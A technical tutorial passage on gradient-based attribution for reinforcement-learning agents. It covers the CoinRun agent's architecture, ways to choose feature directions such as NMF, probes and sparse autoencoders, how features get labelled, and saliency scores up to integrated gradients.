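# Gradient-based attribution from a reinforcement-learning agent's internal features to its environment inputs

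## Agents, observations and gradients

Gradient-based attribution is a family of methods that find which inputs a quantity inside a neural network depends on. An analyst picks the quantity, computes how fast it changes as each input changes, and scores the inputs by that rate. The methods are well established for image classifiers, whose input images do not depend on the network's outputs. A reinforcement-learning agent is a network that learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. It is harder to analyze because its inputs depend partly on its previous actions.

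Training leaves such an agent with internal features. A feature is a single number that the network computes and that appears to stand for something, such as one that rises whenever an obstacle comes into view. Differentiating a feature with respect to the image gives a map of the pixels to which it is sensitive. The map alone does not show that the highlighted pixels caused the feature to rise, or that the feature accounts for what the agent did next, though people who look at such maps tend to conclude both.

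### The loop between agent and environment

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, gives the usual framing. Chapter 3 splits the problem into an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which is everything else. At each discrete time step, the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and selects an action. One step later, the environment returns a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. The agent learns to maximise the return, which in the simplest case is the sum of rewards until the episode ends.

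The chapter's rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, so a robot's motors and sensors fall outside the agent. For a network that plays a video game, the agent is only the network. The figure it controls on the screen is part of the environment, although that figure is also commonly called "the agent", including in most of the papers.

Often the agent does not see the whole state. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, uses the standard term for the partial information that it does receive: an observation. Recurrent networks are a common choice in such settings, because they carry a vector forward from one step to the next and can store in it what the current observation lacks. That vector is the hidden state. One turn of the loop then looks like this:

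- The agent combines its previous hidden state with the new observation: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$.
- It draws an action from a probability distribution that depends on the hidden state: $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$.
- The environment moves to a new state, which depends on the old state and the action: $s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$.
- The environment produces the next observation from that state, $o_{t+1} = g(s_{t+1})$, and the loop starts again.

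The function $\pi$ is the agent's policy. Running the loop produces a rollout, a sequence of observations, hidden states and actions. A non-recurrent agent lacks the term $h_{t-1}$, so its activations at each step depend only on the current observation.

In these equations, the past can affect the present in two ways. An earlier observation can change the hidden state, which the agent carries forward from step to step. An earlier action can also change the environment, and so change a later observation. In a non-recurrent agent, the past can affect the present only through the environment.

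### Actor and critic

Many agents compute a policy and a value function from each observation. The policy gives a probability for each available action, and the value function estimates the return the agent can expect from its present situation if it keeps following that policy. The policy is called the actor and the value function the critic because, as Sutton and Barto explain, the value function assigns credit to the policy's choices or criticises them. During training, the learning algorithm uses the critic's estimates to determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. After training, the agent chooses actions using only the actor.

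The actor and critic commonly share all but their final layers. A feature in a shared layer can therefore feed into both, and it can strongly affect one while barely affecting the other.

### CoinRun

The running example is CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The figure starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. The space between them contains walls, boxes that the figure can land on, stationary buzzsaws, chasms with lava at the bottom, and enemies that walk left and right. Touching a hazard kills the figure. The only reward is a fixed amount for reaching the coin. A level ends when the figure dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 timesteps. A near-optimal player needs between 50 and 500 timesteps.

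The designers built the game to test agents on levels they have never met, so it generates each level from one of $2^{32}$ random seeds. An agent trained on a few hundred levels can do well by memorising them, but with an unlimited supply it has to learn something more general about buzzsaws and gaps. The coin's position did not vary in the same way. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) later moved the coin in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and their trained agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

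At each step the agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image centred on the figure. A single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, and the agent needs to know its own velocity to play well. Cobbe and colleagues list three remedies: feeding the network several recent frames at once, giving it a recurrent memory, or painting the velocity into the image. They report their CoinRun results with the painted version, which gave the fastest learning. In this version, two small squares in the upper left corner show the velocity. The left square's shade gives horizontal velocity, from black for full speed left to white for full speed right. The right square's shade gives vertical velocity, with black for falling and white for rising.

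These squares matter when interpreting any saliency map of a CoinRun agent, a picture of attribution scores laid over the observation. A bright spot in the top left corner may well mean that the network is using the agent's speed, though it looks like an error to someone who expects the network to respond to buzzsaws.

The painted squares also make a recurrent memory unnecessary for CoinRun, and Cobbe and colleagues left it out. They kept it for two related games, where the agent must know where it has already been and the current picture doesn't show this. In CoinRun-Platforms, several coins are scattered over a larger level, and the agent has to explore and sometimes retrace its steps. In RandomMazes, the agent sees only the 9 by 9 patch of cells around it.

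### The 2020 agent

In 2020 a group of interpretability researchers trained a non-recurrent agent on the original CoinRun for around 2 billion timesteps with Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used actor-critic algorithm. The agent's network is convolutional, meaning its early layers slide small filters across the image and record, in channels, how strongly each filter responds at each position.

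The network has five convolutional layers. The first, 1a, has 7 by 7 filters and 16 channels. The other four, 2a, 2b, 3a and 4a, each have 5 by 5 filters and 32 channels. A pooling layer after each of 1a, 2b, 3a and 4a halves the width and height of the grid. Three dense layers follow, with 256, 512 and 10 units. Each unit in a dense layer connects to every unit in the layer before. One of the last ten units is the value output, and the other nine are logits, raw scores that the network converts into probabilities for the nine actions. All layers except the last apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

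The designers made some of these choices with gradients in mind. Max pooling, the common method, passes on only the largest number in each block of four, so the gradient reaches only one of the four positions. This network uses L2 pooling, which combines all four numbers and gives a more continuous gradient. The designers also removed the residual connections, which let information skip layers, so no signal can bypass a layer that an analyst is studying, such as layer 2b.

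The value output is unusually easy to interpret because it estimates expected return, and the only reward is a fixed amount for reaching the coin. Expected return is therefore proportional to the chance of reaching the coin, discounted by a factor of 0.999 for each timestep of delay. If the reward is 1, a position from which the agent is certain to reach the coin in 100 steps has a true value of about 0.90, and one from which it is certain to reach the coin in 500 steps has a true value of about 0.61.

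The trained agent fails about one level in 200, and some of these failures result from its lack of memory. In one, a moving enemy briefly hides a buzzsaw while the figure is in mid-air. The network keeps no record of the hidden buzzsaw, and the figure drifts too far to the right. By the time the buzzsaw reappears, the figure can't avoid it.

### Gradients and the chain rule

A gradient lists, for each input, the rate at which a chosen quantity changes when that input changes slightly and the others are held fixed. In a network with several layers, the chain rule gives each of these rates by multiplying the rates along every path from the input to the chosen quantity and adding the products.

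A network with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Let $x_1$ be the brightness of a pixel on the edge of a buzzsaw and $x_2$ the shade of the horizontal velocity square. The network has two hidden units and a value output (the weights are invented for the purpose):

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad v = 0.8 - 0.4\,u_1 + 0.2\,u_2$$

If $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, then $u_1 = 1.5$. The second unit would be $-0.5$, but the ReLU sets it to 0. The value is $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$.

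When $x_1$ rises slightly, $u_1$ rises twice as much, and $v$ falls by 0.4 for every unit that $u_1$ rises. The path through $u_1$ therefore contributes $2 \times (-0.4) = -0.8$. The path through $u_2$ contributes nothing, because a small change in $x_1$ leaves $u_2$ at zero. So $\partial v/\partial x_1 = -0.8$, and by the same reasoning $\partial v/\partial x_2 = (-1) \times (-0.4) = 0.4$. Increasing $x_1$ by 0.1, to 1.1, raises $u_1$ to 1.7 and lowers $v$ by 0.08, to 0.12, which matches the derivative for $x_1$.

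The gradient is less reliable for larger steps. If the pixel goes from 1 to 0, the gradient predicts that the value will rise by 0.8, to 1.0. In fact, $u_1$ stops falling at zero, $u_2$ becomes active and reaches 0.5, and the value rises only to 0.9. The gradient describes the network only near one input, so it carries no information about $u_2$, which is inactive there but affects the value elsewhere. Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input, was designed largely to address this limitation.

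The arithmetic for a real agent is the same, but there is more of it. Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients for training, starts at the chosen quantity and works backwards through the layers. A single pass gives the quantity's rate of change with respect to each of the $64 \times 64 \times 3 = 12{,}288$ numbers in a CoinRun image.

### Four questions about a feature

Suppose the feature of interest is $u_1$ in the small network, a crude buzzsaw detector. In the calculation above, the derivative of $u_1$ with respect to the pixel is 2, and the derivative of the value with respect to $u_1$ is $-0.4$. Their product is $-0.8$, which alone doesn't determine the two factors. Langosco and colleagues computed combined derivatives of this kind when they differentiated their critic's output with respect to the image. These relate pixels to value but don't isolate the contribution of any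 particular feature in between.

Attribution for an agent acting in a loop raises two further questions, one about earlier observations and one about earlier actions. In the table, $z_t$ is the feature at step $t$ and $y_t$ is an output, either the value or the logit of one action.

| Question | Gradient | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the current observation drive the feature? | $\dfrac{\partial z_t}{\partial o_t}$, with $h_{t-1}$ fixed | The agent's network |
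| Which earlier observations drive it through memory? | $\dfrac{\partial z_t}{\partial h_t}\,\dfrac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \cdots \dfrac{\partial h_{t-k}}{\partial o_{t-k}}$, with later observations fixed | A recurrent agent |
| Which earlier actions drive it through the environment? | $\dfrac{\partial z_t}{\partial o_t}\,\dfrac{\partial o_t}{\partial a_{t-1}}$ for the step before, with more factors for earlier ones | A differentiable environment, or a substitute for one |
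| What does the feature do to the output? | $\dfrac{\partial y_t}{\partial z_t}$ | The part of the network after the feature |

The hidden buzzsaw shows why the current observation and memory need separate treatment. A recurrent agent's buzzsaw feature might stay high while the enemy blocks the view. The current image would then contain no buzzsaw pixels for the gradient to highlight, and an analyst who looked only at that gradient might conclude that the feature had misfired. The gradient through the hidden state could point to the frame a few steps earlier in which the buzzsaw was visible. For the 2020 agent, the gradient through the hidden state is zero by construction.

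Actions affect later features through the environment. If the agent presses right, the figure speeds up, and the game draws a lighter square in the next image. A feature that depends on the square then changes because of the action, although no connection inside the network runs from the action to the feature. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft on interpreting a CoinRun agent with a hidden state, calls information that travels this way external memory. The gradient along this route includes the factor $\partial o_t/\partial a_{t-1}$, which is unavailable because the game engine is ordinary program code and provides no gradients. The draft's remedy is to train a second neural network to imitate the game.

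With such an imitation in place, backpropagation through the whole system adds together two effects of the observation at step $t-1$ on the feature at step $t$. The observation can affect the feature through the hidden state, and it can also change the action, which changes the next image. To measure either effect alone, the analyst has to block the other.

A map over the observation cannot show how a feature affects the output, because that effect occurs downstream of the feature. If the feature is the activation along a unit direction $w$ in the hidden state $h$, the output $y$ changes with it at the rate $w \cdot \nabla_{h} y$, the component of the output's gradient along that direction. *Saliency as causality* uses this kind of alignment to measure how much a direction contributes to an action. The result also depends on which output the analyst chooses. If a buzzsaw feature sharply lowers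 the value, that shows its effect on the critic. Whether it makes the agent jump depends on how it changes the nine action logits relative to one another, since raising or lowering all nine by the same amount leaves every action's probability unchanged.

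## What counts as a learned feature

Backpropagation starts from a single number, so an analyst who wants to know what drives an agent's response to buzzsaws first has to choose a number that measures this response. Layer 2b of the 2020 CoinRun agent has 32 channels at every position of its grid, and any weighted sum of their activations is a candidate. If $h$ is a vector of activations and $v$ is a vector of weights of the same length, the feature is

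$$z = v \cdot h = \sum_i v_i h_i$$

and $v$ is the feature direction. The gradient of $z$ with respect to the observation is the same weighted sum of the individual gradients, $\nabla_o z = \sum_i v_i \nabla_o h_i$. Two analysts who study the same frame and the same layer but choose different directions will therefore get different saliency maps, without either having made a mistake.

### Why single neurons mislead

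The simplest direction has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else, so that $z$ is the activation of one neuron. This works badly if the neuron responds to several unrelated things. Suppose $b$ measures how prominent a buzzsaw is in the image, $e$ does the same for an enemy, and two neurons respond to both (the numbers are invented):

$$h_1 = 2b + e, \qquad h_2 = b + 2e$$

The neuron $h_1$ rises whenever a buzzsaw appears, but it also responds to enemies, so calling it the buzzsaw neuron would be misleading. Its gradient gives enemies half as much weight as buzzsaws, which means $h_1 = 2$ could indicate a buzzsaw with $b = 1$ or an enemy with $e = 2$. Neither neuron isolates the buzzsaw, but the direction $v = (2/3, -1/3)$ does, because the weighted sum $(2h_1 - h_2)/3$ equals $b$.

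This direction differs from $(2, 1)$, the direction in which a buzzsaw moves the activations. Projecting onto $(2, 1)$ gives $5b + 4e$, which is almost as sensitive to enemies as to buzzsaws. Papers use "feature direction" for both, so readers may need to check which one an author has differentiated.

Now suppose a coin raises both neurons by the same amount. A direction that ignores enemies and coins would need to have a dot product of 0 with both $(1, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$. Only the zero vector does, so no direction isolates the buzzsaw any more. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes robot policies as representing far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so that each coordinate mixes parts of many. This is usually called superposition.

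### Ways to choose a direction

| Candidate | The direction $v$ | What the analyst supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 1 for one unit, 0 for the rest | A choice of unit |
| Channel | 1 for one channel, 0 for the rest, at every position of the grid | A choice of channel, and a position or a rule for combining positions |
| Principal component | The direction along which activations vary most, at right angles to earlier components | Recorded activations |
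| Independent component | One of several directions whose readings are as statistically independent as possible | Recorded activations and a number of components |
| NMF direction | One of a few non-negative vectors that add up to approximate the data | Non-negative data and a number of directions |
| Linear probe | The weights of a linear model that predicts a chosen concept | Activations with a label for each |
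| Sparse-autoencoder latent | A row of a trained encoder, followed by a threshold | Many recorded activations, a number of latents and a degree of sparsity |

Principal components take little compute to find, but they follow variance, which has no particular connection to objects. If buzzsaws and enemies vary independently and by equal amounts, the first principal component of the two neurons points along $(1, 1)$ and the second along $(1, -1)$. Their readings are proportional to $b + e$ and $b - e$. An analyst could mistake the first for a general hazard feature when it only reflects how the two neurons overlap. Independent component analysis can usually recover $b$ and $e$ from the same data because they are independent in this example, but objects in a game often aren't. In CoinRun, for example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level.

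Single channels are sometimes good features on their own. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 hidden-state channels of a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They could label 75 of the channels. Of these, 20 mark the squares from which a box will later move in a particular direction, 10 do the same for the figure that the agent controls, and 8 mark the positions of targets, boxes or the figure. They found no pattern in the other 21 channels.

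With a linear probe, the analyst starts from a concept and looks for a direction in the network's activations that predicts it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on a Sokoban network of the same design. For each square, one set of probes predicts whether the agent will next push a box off it up, down, left or right, or will never push one off it. Each probe projects the 32 activations at that square onto one vector for each of these five answers and predicts the answer with the largest projection. A probe could in principle learn to solve the puzzle itself instead of reading off something the network has already computed. To check for this, they trained comparison probes on the raw observation, and these did far worse.

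Even a probe that predicts well may have found information that the agent hardly uses. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) edited the hidden state along each probe's direction and counted how often the agent's action changed to match. They also measured each probe's F1 score, which is high only if the probe finds most true cases and raises few false alarms. The probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4%, and its edits worked 49.3% of the time. The probe for the figure's own directions scored 72.3%, but its edits worked only 7.1% of the time. The test may account for some of this gap, because the channels for the figure's movement matter only when it isn't pushing a box, as Taufeeque and colleagues noted in 2025. A saliency map for such a probe can correctly show what drives the probe's output and still reveal little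 about the agent's choices.

### Factorizing activations and attributions

The designers of the 2020 CoinRun agent had no list of concepts to probe for, so they used non-negative matrix factorization, or NMF. They sampled a few thousand observations at wide intervals from the agent's play and recorded the activations of layer 2b. They arranged these in a matrix $A$ with one row for every position in every observation and one column for each of the 32 channels. NMF approximates this matrix as a product of two smaller ones:

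$$A \approx WV, \qquad W \ge 0, \quad V \ge 0$$

Each row of $V$ is a direction over the 32 channels, and $W$ gives the amount of each direction at each position. Neither matrix has negative entries, so the directions cannot cancel one another. The fit does not use information about where in the image each set of activations came from.

With 16 directions, the method gave recognisable features: coins, buzzsaws, steps, the ends of platforms, and walls facing left. The directions were close to one-hot. Each put nearly all its weight on one channel, so the method had mostly picked out individual channels.

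Many of these 16 features describe scenery, because NMF mainly reproduces whatever is large in the data, and walls produce large activations whether or not they affect the agent's play. The designers got better results by factorizing attributions to the value output. They computed these with integrated gradients, which multiplies each activation by the average gradient of the value with respect to it as all the activations increase together from zero. Attributions can be negative, so the designers separated the positive and negative parts and stacked them as extra rows before running NMF. When they reduced the attributions to four directions, these corresponded to a buzzsaw, a coin, an enemy moving left, and an agent or enemy moving right. The first four directions from the activations were less relevant to play.

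An invented example shows why it matters whether NMF is applied to activations or attributions. A wall channel has an activation of 5, and the value rises by 0.001 for each unit of it. A buzzsaw channel has an activation of 1, and the value falls by 0.05 for each unit. The wall's activation is five times the buzzsaw's, but their attributions are 0.005 and −0.05, so the buzzsaw's attribution is ten times as large in magnitude. With only four directions available, NMF applied to attributions uses them for channels like the buzzsaw's.

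The drawback is that the directions depend on the chosen output and on the frames. This procedure would miss a feature that affected only the actor, because that feature would have no value attribution. One of the designers later raised the dependence on frames as a problem with the study by Langosco and colleagues, who had both selected their directions and computed their attributions on levels with a moved coin. A coin direction might still have affected the value in those levels, but too weakly for NMF to select it. He suggested selecting directions on ordinary levels and then measuring their attributions on the altered ones.

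Rare frames, which are often the ones an analyst most wants to explain, cause a related problem. In one frame, the 2020 agent's network mistook the crouching figure for a buzzsaw, and its value estimate fell from 94% to 85% for a single timestep. In frames like this one, a large part of the attribution often lay outside all the NMF directions. The designers guessed that this happened because NMF weights every frame equally, so a few strange ones barely influence the result.

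### Sparse autoencoders

NMF and probes cannot separate more things than there are neurons if all of those things can appear together. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, relies on the hope that only a few appear at once. It is a second network that learns to rebuild recorded activations from a short list of ingredients. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), a study of chess and Othello models, gives the exact form:

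$$h \approx \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(h)\, d_i + b$$

Each $d_i$ is a unit vector, and $b$ is a constant. The coefficients $f_i(h)$, called latents, are never negative, and almost all are zero for any given $h$. The latents usually far outnumber the neurons.

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), which studies robot policies, uses a common design for computing the latents. The encoder subtracts a constant vector from $h$, multiplies the result by a weight matrix, adds another constant and applies a ReLU. It then keeps only the largest results and sets the others to zero. The study uses 2,048 latents, of which at most 64 can be active at once. While a latent is active, its gradient with respect to $h$ is its row of the weight matrix. This row corresponds to $(2/3, -1/3)$ in the two-neuron example, and $d_i$ corresponds to $(2, 1)$. An inactive latent has a gradient of zero and therefore a blank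 saliency map, so differentiating it can't show why the network failed to detect something.

The threshold lets an SAE handle the coin. With each object at strength 1, a latent that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$ equals 1 for a lone buzzsaw and 0 for a lone enemy or coin. But if a buzzsaw and an enemy appear together, both neurons equal 3 and the latent falls to 0. How well the method works therefore depends on how often such objects appear together in the game.

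In two convolutional agents, SAEs have added little to what researchers could already learn from the channels. In their 2024 Sokoban study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained SAEs on the 32 hidden-state activations at each square. Every interpretable latent they found corresponded to a single channel. The latents for the agent's next move had F1 scores 5.9% lower on average than the matching channels. For target positions, the scores were almost equal, at 98.0% and 97.8%.

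The other agent plays Heist, a maze game in which it must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to reach a gem. Its network is closely related to the 2020 CoinRun network. Researchers recorded its activations along the same path several times, with a different object at the end each time. The same channels rose and fell together in every version, although the researchers had expected different channels to respond to different objects. The average correlation was above 0.93 in both layers they compared, and the object changed only the overall level. SAEs with four times as many latents as channels showed the same pattern. They had reconstructed the layer well enough that the agent played about as well on the reconstructed activations as on the originals, so poor reconstruction doesn't explain the result.

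Such a network may have no single channel or latent that is "the green key feature". A linear probe on layer 3a could still identify the agent's current target 99.3% of the time, so a combination of channels carries the information. The researchers also set single latents to chosen values and found that one latent could send the agent towards several different objects. But most of the values that worked were beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so this is weaker evidence about how the agent ordinarily uses the latents. The study covers one game and mostly one saved copy of the network.

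Human concepts needn't match latents one to one in other networks either. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) looked for latents that represent a connection between two cells of a maze. Comparing mazes with and without a connection identified these latents only in some cases, because several could be active for the same connection. The researchers then trained decision trees to find them.

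Choosing the number of latents is a separate problem. DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, trained SAEs on networks that estimate the value of each action in a simple task. Some latents were interpretable, but many were dead, meaning they never became active. The best-performing networks tended to produce a similar number of dead latents. DuPlessie suggests that the number of live latents may approximate the number of features the task needs, but the evidence comes from one toy problem.

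### How a feature gets its name

All these methods except the probe return an unlabeled vector. The usual way to label it is to look at dataset examples. For each NMF direction in the CoinRun agent, researchers found the observations and positions with the strongest activation and displayed the image patch at each position. They limited how many examples could come from the same position so that the patches would vary, then wrote a label by hand based on the patches.

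One of the 16 labels was "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and every example for this feature contained a buzzsaw. When the designers followed the feature through whole episodes, it often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw nearby. One of them later explained that the method shows only the most extreme cases, so an object with a small weight in the feature can appear in nearly all of them. Suppose the feature equals 1 for any platform and gains another 0.1 if there is a buzzsaw beside it. Even if thousands of bare platforms score 1.0 and only a few platforms with buzzsaws score 1.1, the highest-scoring examples will all contain buzzsaws.

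What a direction represents can also depend on position, because the figure and the velocity squares never move within a CoinRun image. Searching for the strongest example separately at each position accounts for this. For the coin direction, the search found white velocity squares in the top left corner, so the "coin" feature also responds strongly when the figure is running right at full speed.

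Counting how often a latent and its labelled concept occur together is a stricter test of the label than looking at examples. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for a transformer agent that sorts coloured shapes into four buckets. The agent has to work out from accepted and rejected moves which of two hidden rules determines the bucket for each shape. For each latent and each concept, such as "the agent chose a circle", they calculated precision, which is how often the concept was present when the latent was active. They then grouped all the latents with a precision of at least 0.8 for a concept and calculated the group's recall, which is how often at least one of these latents was active when the concept was present.

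Average recall was 0.785 for shapes and 1.000 for buckets. But when any latent in a bucket's group was active, the agent had chosen that bucket only 51.3% of the time, because the few false positives from each latent add up across a large group. The SAE was also trained to predict the agent's action scores, so some of the match between latents and actions is by design.

Tan and colleagues still described individual latents based on the 64 decisions with the highest activation. One latent is active at the start of an episode when the agent sends a circle to bucket 1, a move that succeeds about half the time. They interpret it as the agent trying out one of the two rules. This interpretation fits the game well, but the platform example is a reason to check weaker activations too before accepting it.

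### Images made by gradient ascent

Analysts can also try to create an image that activates a feature instead of searching for one. They start with random noise, compute the gradient of the feature with respect to the pixels, change the pixels a little in that direction, and repeat. On networks that classify photographs, this method often produces recognisable textures and parts of objects. On the CoinRun agent, it produced clouds of colour with no recognisable patterns for every layer after the first.

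The designers tried many ways to fix this, but none noticeably helped. They shifted the image slightly between steps, penalised extreme colours, and maximised other quantities, including activation along NMF directions. They also retrained the agent with randomly generated sprites and with noise added to its images. Their explanation is that CoinRun requires little visual ability. An agent can recognise each object from a small arrangement of pixels, and such shortcuts work on real frames but behave unpredictably on the strange images that gradient ascent passes through.

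Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had encountered the same failure with agents that play Atari games. To avoid it, they restricted the search to images that resemble the game. They trained a generative model on 10,000 frames from an agent's play to turn a list of 100 numbers into a frame. They then used gradient ascent to adjust those numbers instead of the pixels.

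An ordinary generative model loses small objects because a ball a few pixels wide contributes almost nothing to the total error. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore gave more weight to errors in pixels where the agent's gradient was large, and penalised the model if the agent responded differently to a reconstructed frame than to the original. They tested the model by having agents play from reconstructed frames. In Pong, the agent scored 14 on real frames, −8 on the ordinary model's reconstructions and 14 on theirs. In Q*bert, the score fell from 64 on real frames to 31 on their model's reconstructions, so the model still lost something the agent needed.

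The researchers used the generated images to look for flaws in the agents. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the frames that maximised the value of each action often showed very little oxygen, even though moving up is the only sensible action in that situation. The agent apparently hadn't learned to surface, and when the researchers watched it play, it died mainly from suffocation. They also trained an agent to drive in a simulator where pedestrians crossed carefully. None of the images generated for low expected return showed a car about to hit someone, and the agent ran over pedestrians in a version where they were distracted.

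These images maximise the agent's outputs, such as the value of braking, rather than its hidden features, but the same search would work for any hidden feature $v \cdot h$. Each Atari image is a single frame, and the driving agent received a short stack of frames, so the method can't show a feature that depends on a longer history. Optimising a whole rollout requires a model of how the game responds to actions.

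### Training levels and interpretable features

Researchers found recognisable objects in layer 2b of the 2020 agent, but had much less success in other layers. CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects in each level, but uses only a handful of sprites and a few fixed rules of movement. This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis, which predicts that the features that detect objects will usually be interpretable if the arrangement of objects varies enough in training, but not if it varies too little. The same should hold for small visual patterns and for the game's rules of movement. They reasoned that an agent that sees little variety can memorise it, and memorised details don't correspond to anything a person would name.

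To test this, they trained agents on different numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000, with two models for each number. Two researchers then scored eight features from each model, judging whether the feature consistently responded to the same kinds of object and whether its value attribution made sense. Neither was told how many levels the model had been trained on. Each cell in the table gives the figures for the first and second model.

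| Training levels | Unseen levels completed (%) | Interpretable features, rater 1 (%) | Interpretable features, rater 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.8 / 64.1 | 52.5 / 15.0 | 8.8 / 3.8 |
| 300 | 67.0 / 67.6 | 22.5 / 13.8 | 8.8 / 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 74.9 / 73.5 | 11.3 / 15.0 | 10.0 / 21.3 |
| 3,000 | 89.9 / 90.4 | 45.0 / 23.8 | 26.3 / 45.0 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 / 97.4 | 90.0 / 53.8 | 56.3 / 72.5 |
| 30,000 | 98.7 / 98.9 | 75.0 / 90.0 | 90.0 / 83.8 |
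| 100,000 | 99.3 / 99.4 | 91.3 / 96.3 | 70.0 / 77.5 |

The average of the four scores rises from 20% for models trained on 100 levels to 84% for models trained on 100,000, with most of the rise between 1,000 and 10,000. Every model completed more than 99% of its training levels, so a high training score doesn't show whether the features will make sense. One model trained on 100 levels had a value estimate that climbed smoothly through each level, as if it had memorised how many timesteps remained, and its features focused on background objects.

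The scores are rough. For the first model at 100 levels, one rater judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.8%. The designers acknowledged that the raters could partly guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the value graphs, and that they stopped collecting scores once the trend looked clear, which introduces selection bias. *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pvarelal, 2024) used 15 hired raters to judge whether groups of game clips formed coherent categories, which better guards against one person's habits. But they rated clusters from a specially modified agent, so their results don't settle whether feature directions are interpretable.

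The experiment also doesn't show what causes the change. More levels improved both generalization and interpretability, and the design can't separate the two. Retraining with random sprites made the pixels more varied, but gradient ascent still produced clouds of colour, which doesn't fit a simple version of the hypothesis. The designers called the hypothesis highly unproven.

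## Tracing a feature to the current observation

Once an analyst has chosen a feature direction $v$, one forward pass and one backward pass give the rate at which the feature $z = v \cdot h$ changes with each pixel of the observation $o$. If the agent has a memory, the analyst holds the previous hidden state fixed so that the result covers only the current observation.

Analysts turn these rates into scores in several ways. The scores measure different things, so they can give completely different results for the same feature in the same frame.

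### The plain gradient

The simplest score for pixel value $i$ is the gradient itself:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial z}{\partial o_i}$$

Most work on saliency maps differentiates one of the network's outputs. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several kinds of saliency map for game-playing agents and gives the same formula for the activations of an intermediate layer.

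A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so the analyst has to combine three gradients before drawing a map. Adding their absolute values is common, but it hides whether a pixel raises or lowers the feature. If the analyst then divides each frame's scores by that frame's maximum, the brightest pixel is equally bright in every map, even when the feature barely responds to anything in the frame. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, tried this scaling on videos of Atari games and found that the highlights flashed from frame to frame. Scaling over the whole video gave smoother maps and kept weak responses dim.

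The network's design also limits what a map can show. In the 2020 CoinRun agent, the filter and pooling sizes limit each position in layer 2b to a patch of 24 by 24 pixels, so the gradient of a buzzsaw feature at one position is zero outside that patch. An analyst can add up the feature over all positions to get a map of the whole image, but then can't tell which position each pixel affected.

### A feature with two cues

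Every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a long wall, so a network could learn a feature that rises when either comes into view. Let $x_1$ be how visible the coin is and $x_2$ how visible the wall is, each from 0 to 1. An invented feature of this kind is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

It equals 0 when neither object is in view, and 1 when either or both are.

Suppose the coin and the wall are both fully in view, so the input is $(1, 1)$. The ReLU receives $-1$ and outputs 0. A small change in either input leaves that output at 0, so the gradient with respect to both inputs is 0. The saliency map is blank, even though the feature is at its maximum and depends only on these two inputs.

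Removing only one object doesn't reveal the dependence either, because the feature stays at 1 without the coin ($f(0, 1) = 1$) or without the wall ($f(1, 0) = 1$). It drops to 0 only when both are removed. The gradient is correct, since the feature is insensitive to small changes at $(1, 1)$, but the blank map doesn't show that the feature is unrelated to coins.

### Gradient times input

Multiplying each gradient by the value of its input gives a second score:

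$$o_i \, \frac{\partial z}{\partial o_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input estimates how much the feature's activation would drop if the input were set to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant. The estimate is exact for a linear feature. For the two-cue feature at $(1, 1)$, it is again 0 for both inputs.

In the small network from the first section, whose value output depends on a buzzsaw pixel and a velocity square, the pixel's score is $1 \times (-0.8) = -0.8$ and the square's score is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. The pixel's score overstates its effect, since setting the pixel to zero raises the value by only 0.7.

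The gradient-times-input score also depends on how the image encodes information. Black usually has the value 0, so a black pixel scores 0 whatever its gradient. For example, even if a feature depended entirely on the square that shows horizontal velocity in CoinRun, that square would score 0 whenever the figure ran left at full speed, because it is then black.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids relying on the gradient at a single point. It starts from a baseline $u$, moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and averages the gradient along the way. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), a study of image classifiers, gives the standard formula:

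$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, u) = (x_i - u_i) \int_0^1 \partial_i f\big(u + \alpha (x - u)\big) \, d\alpha$$

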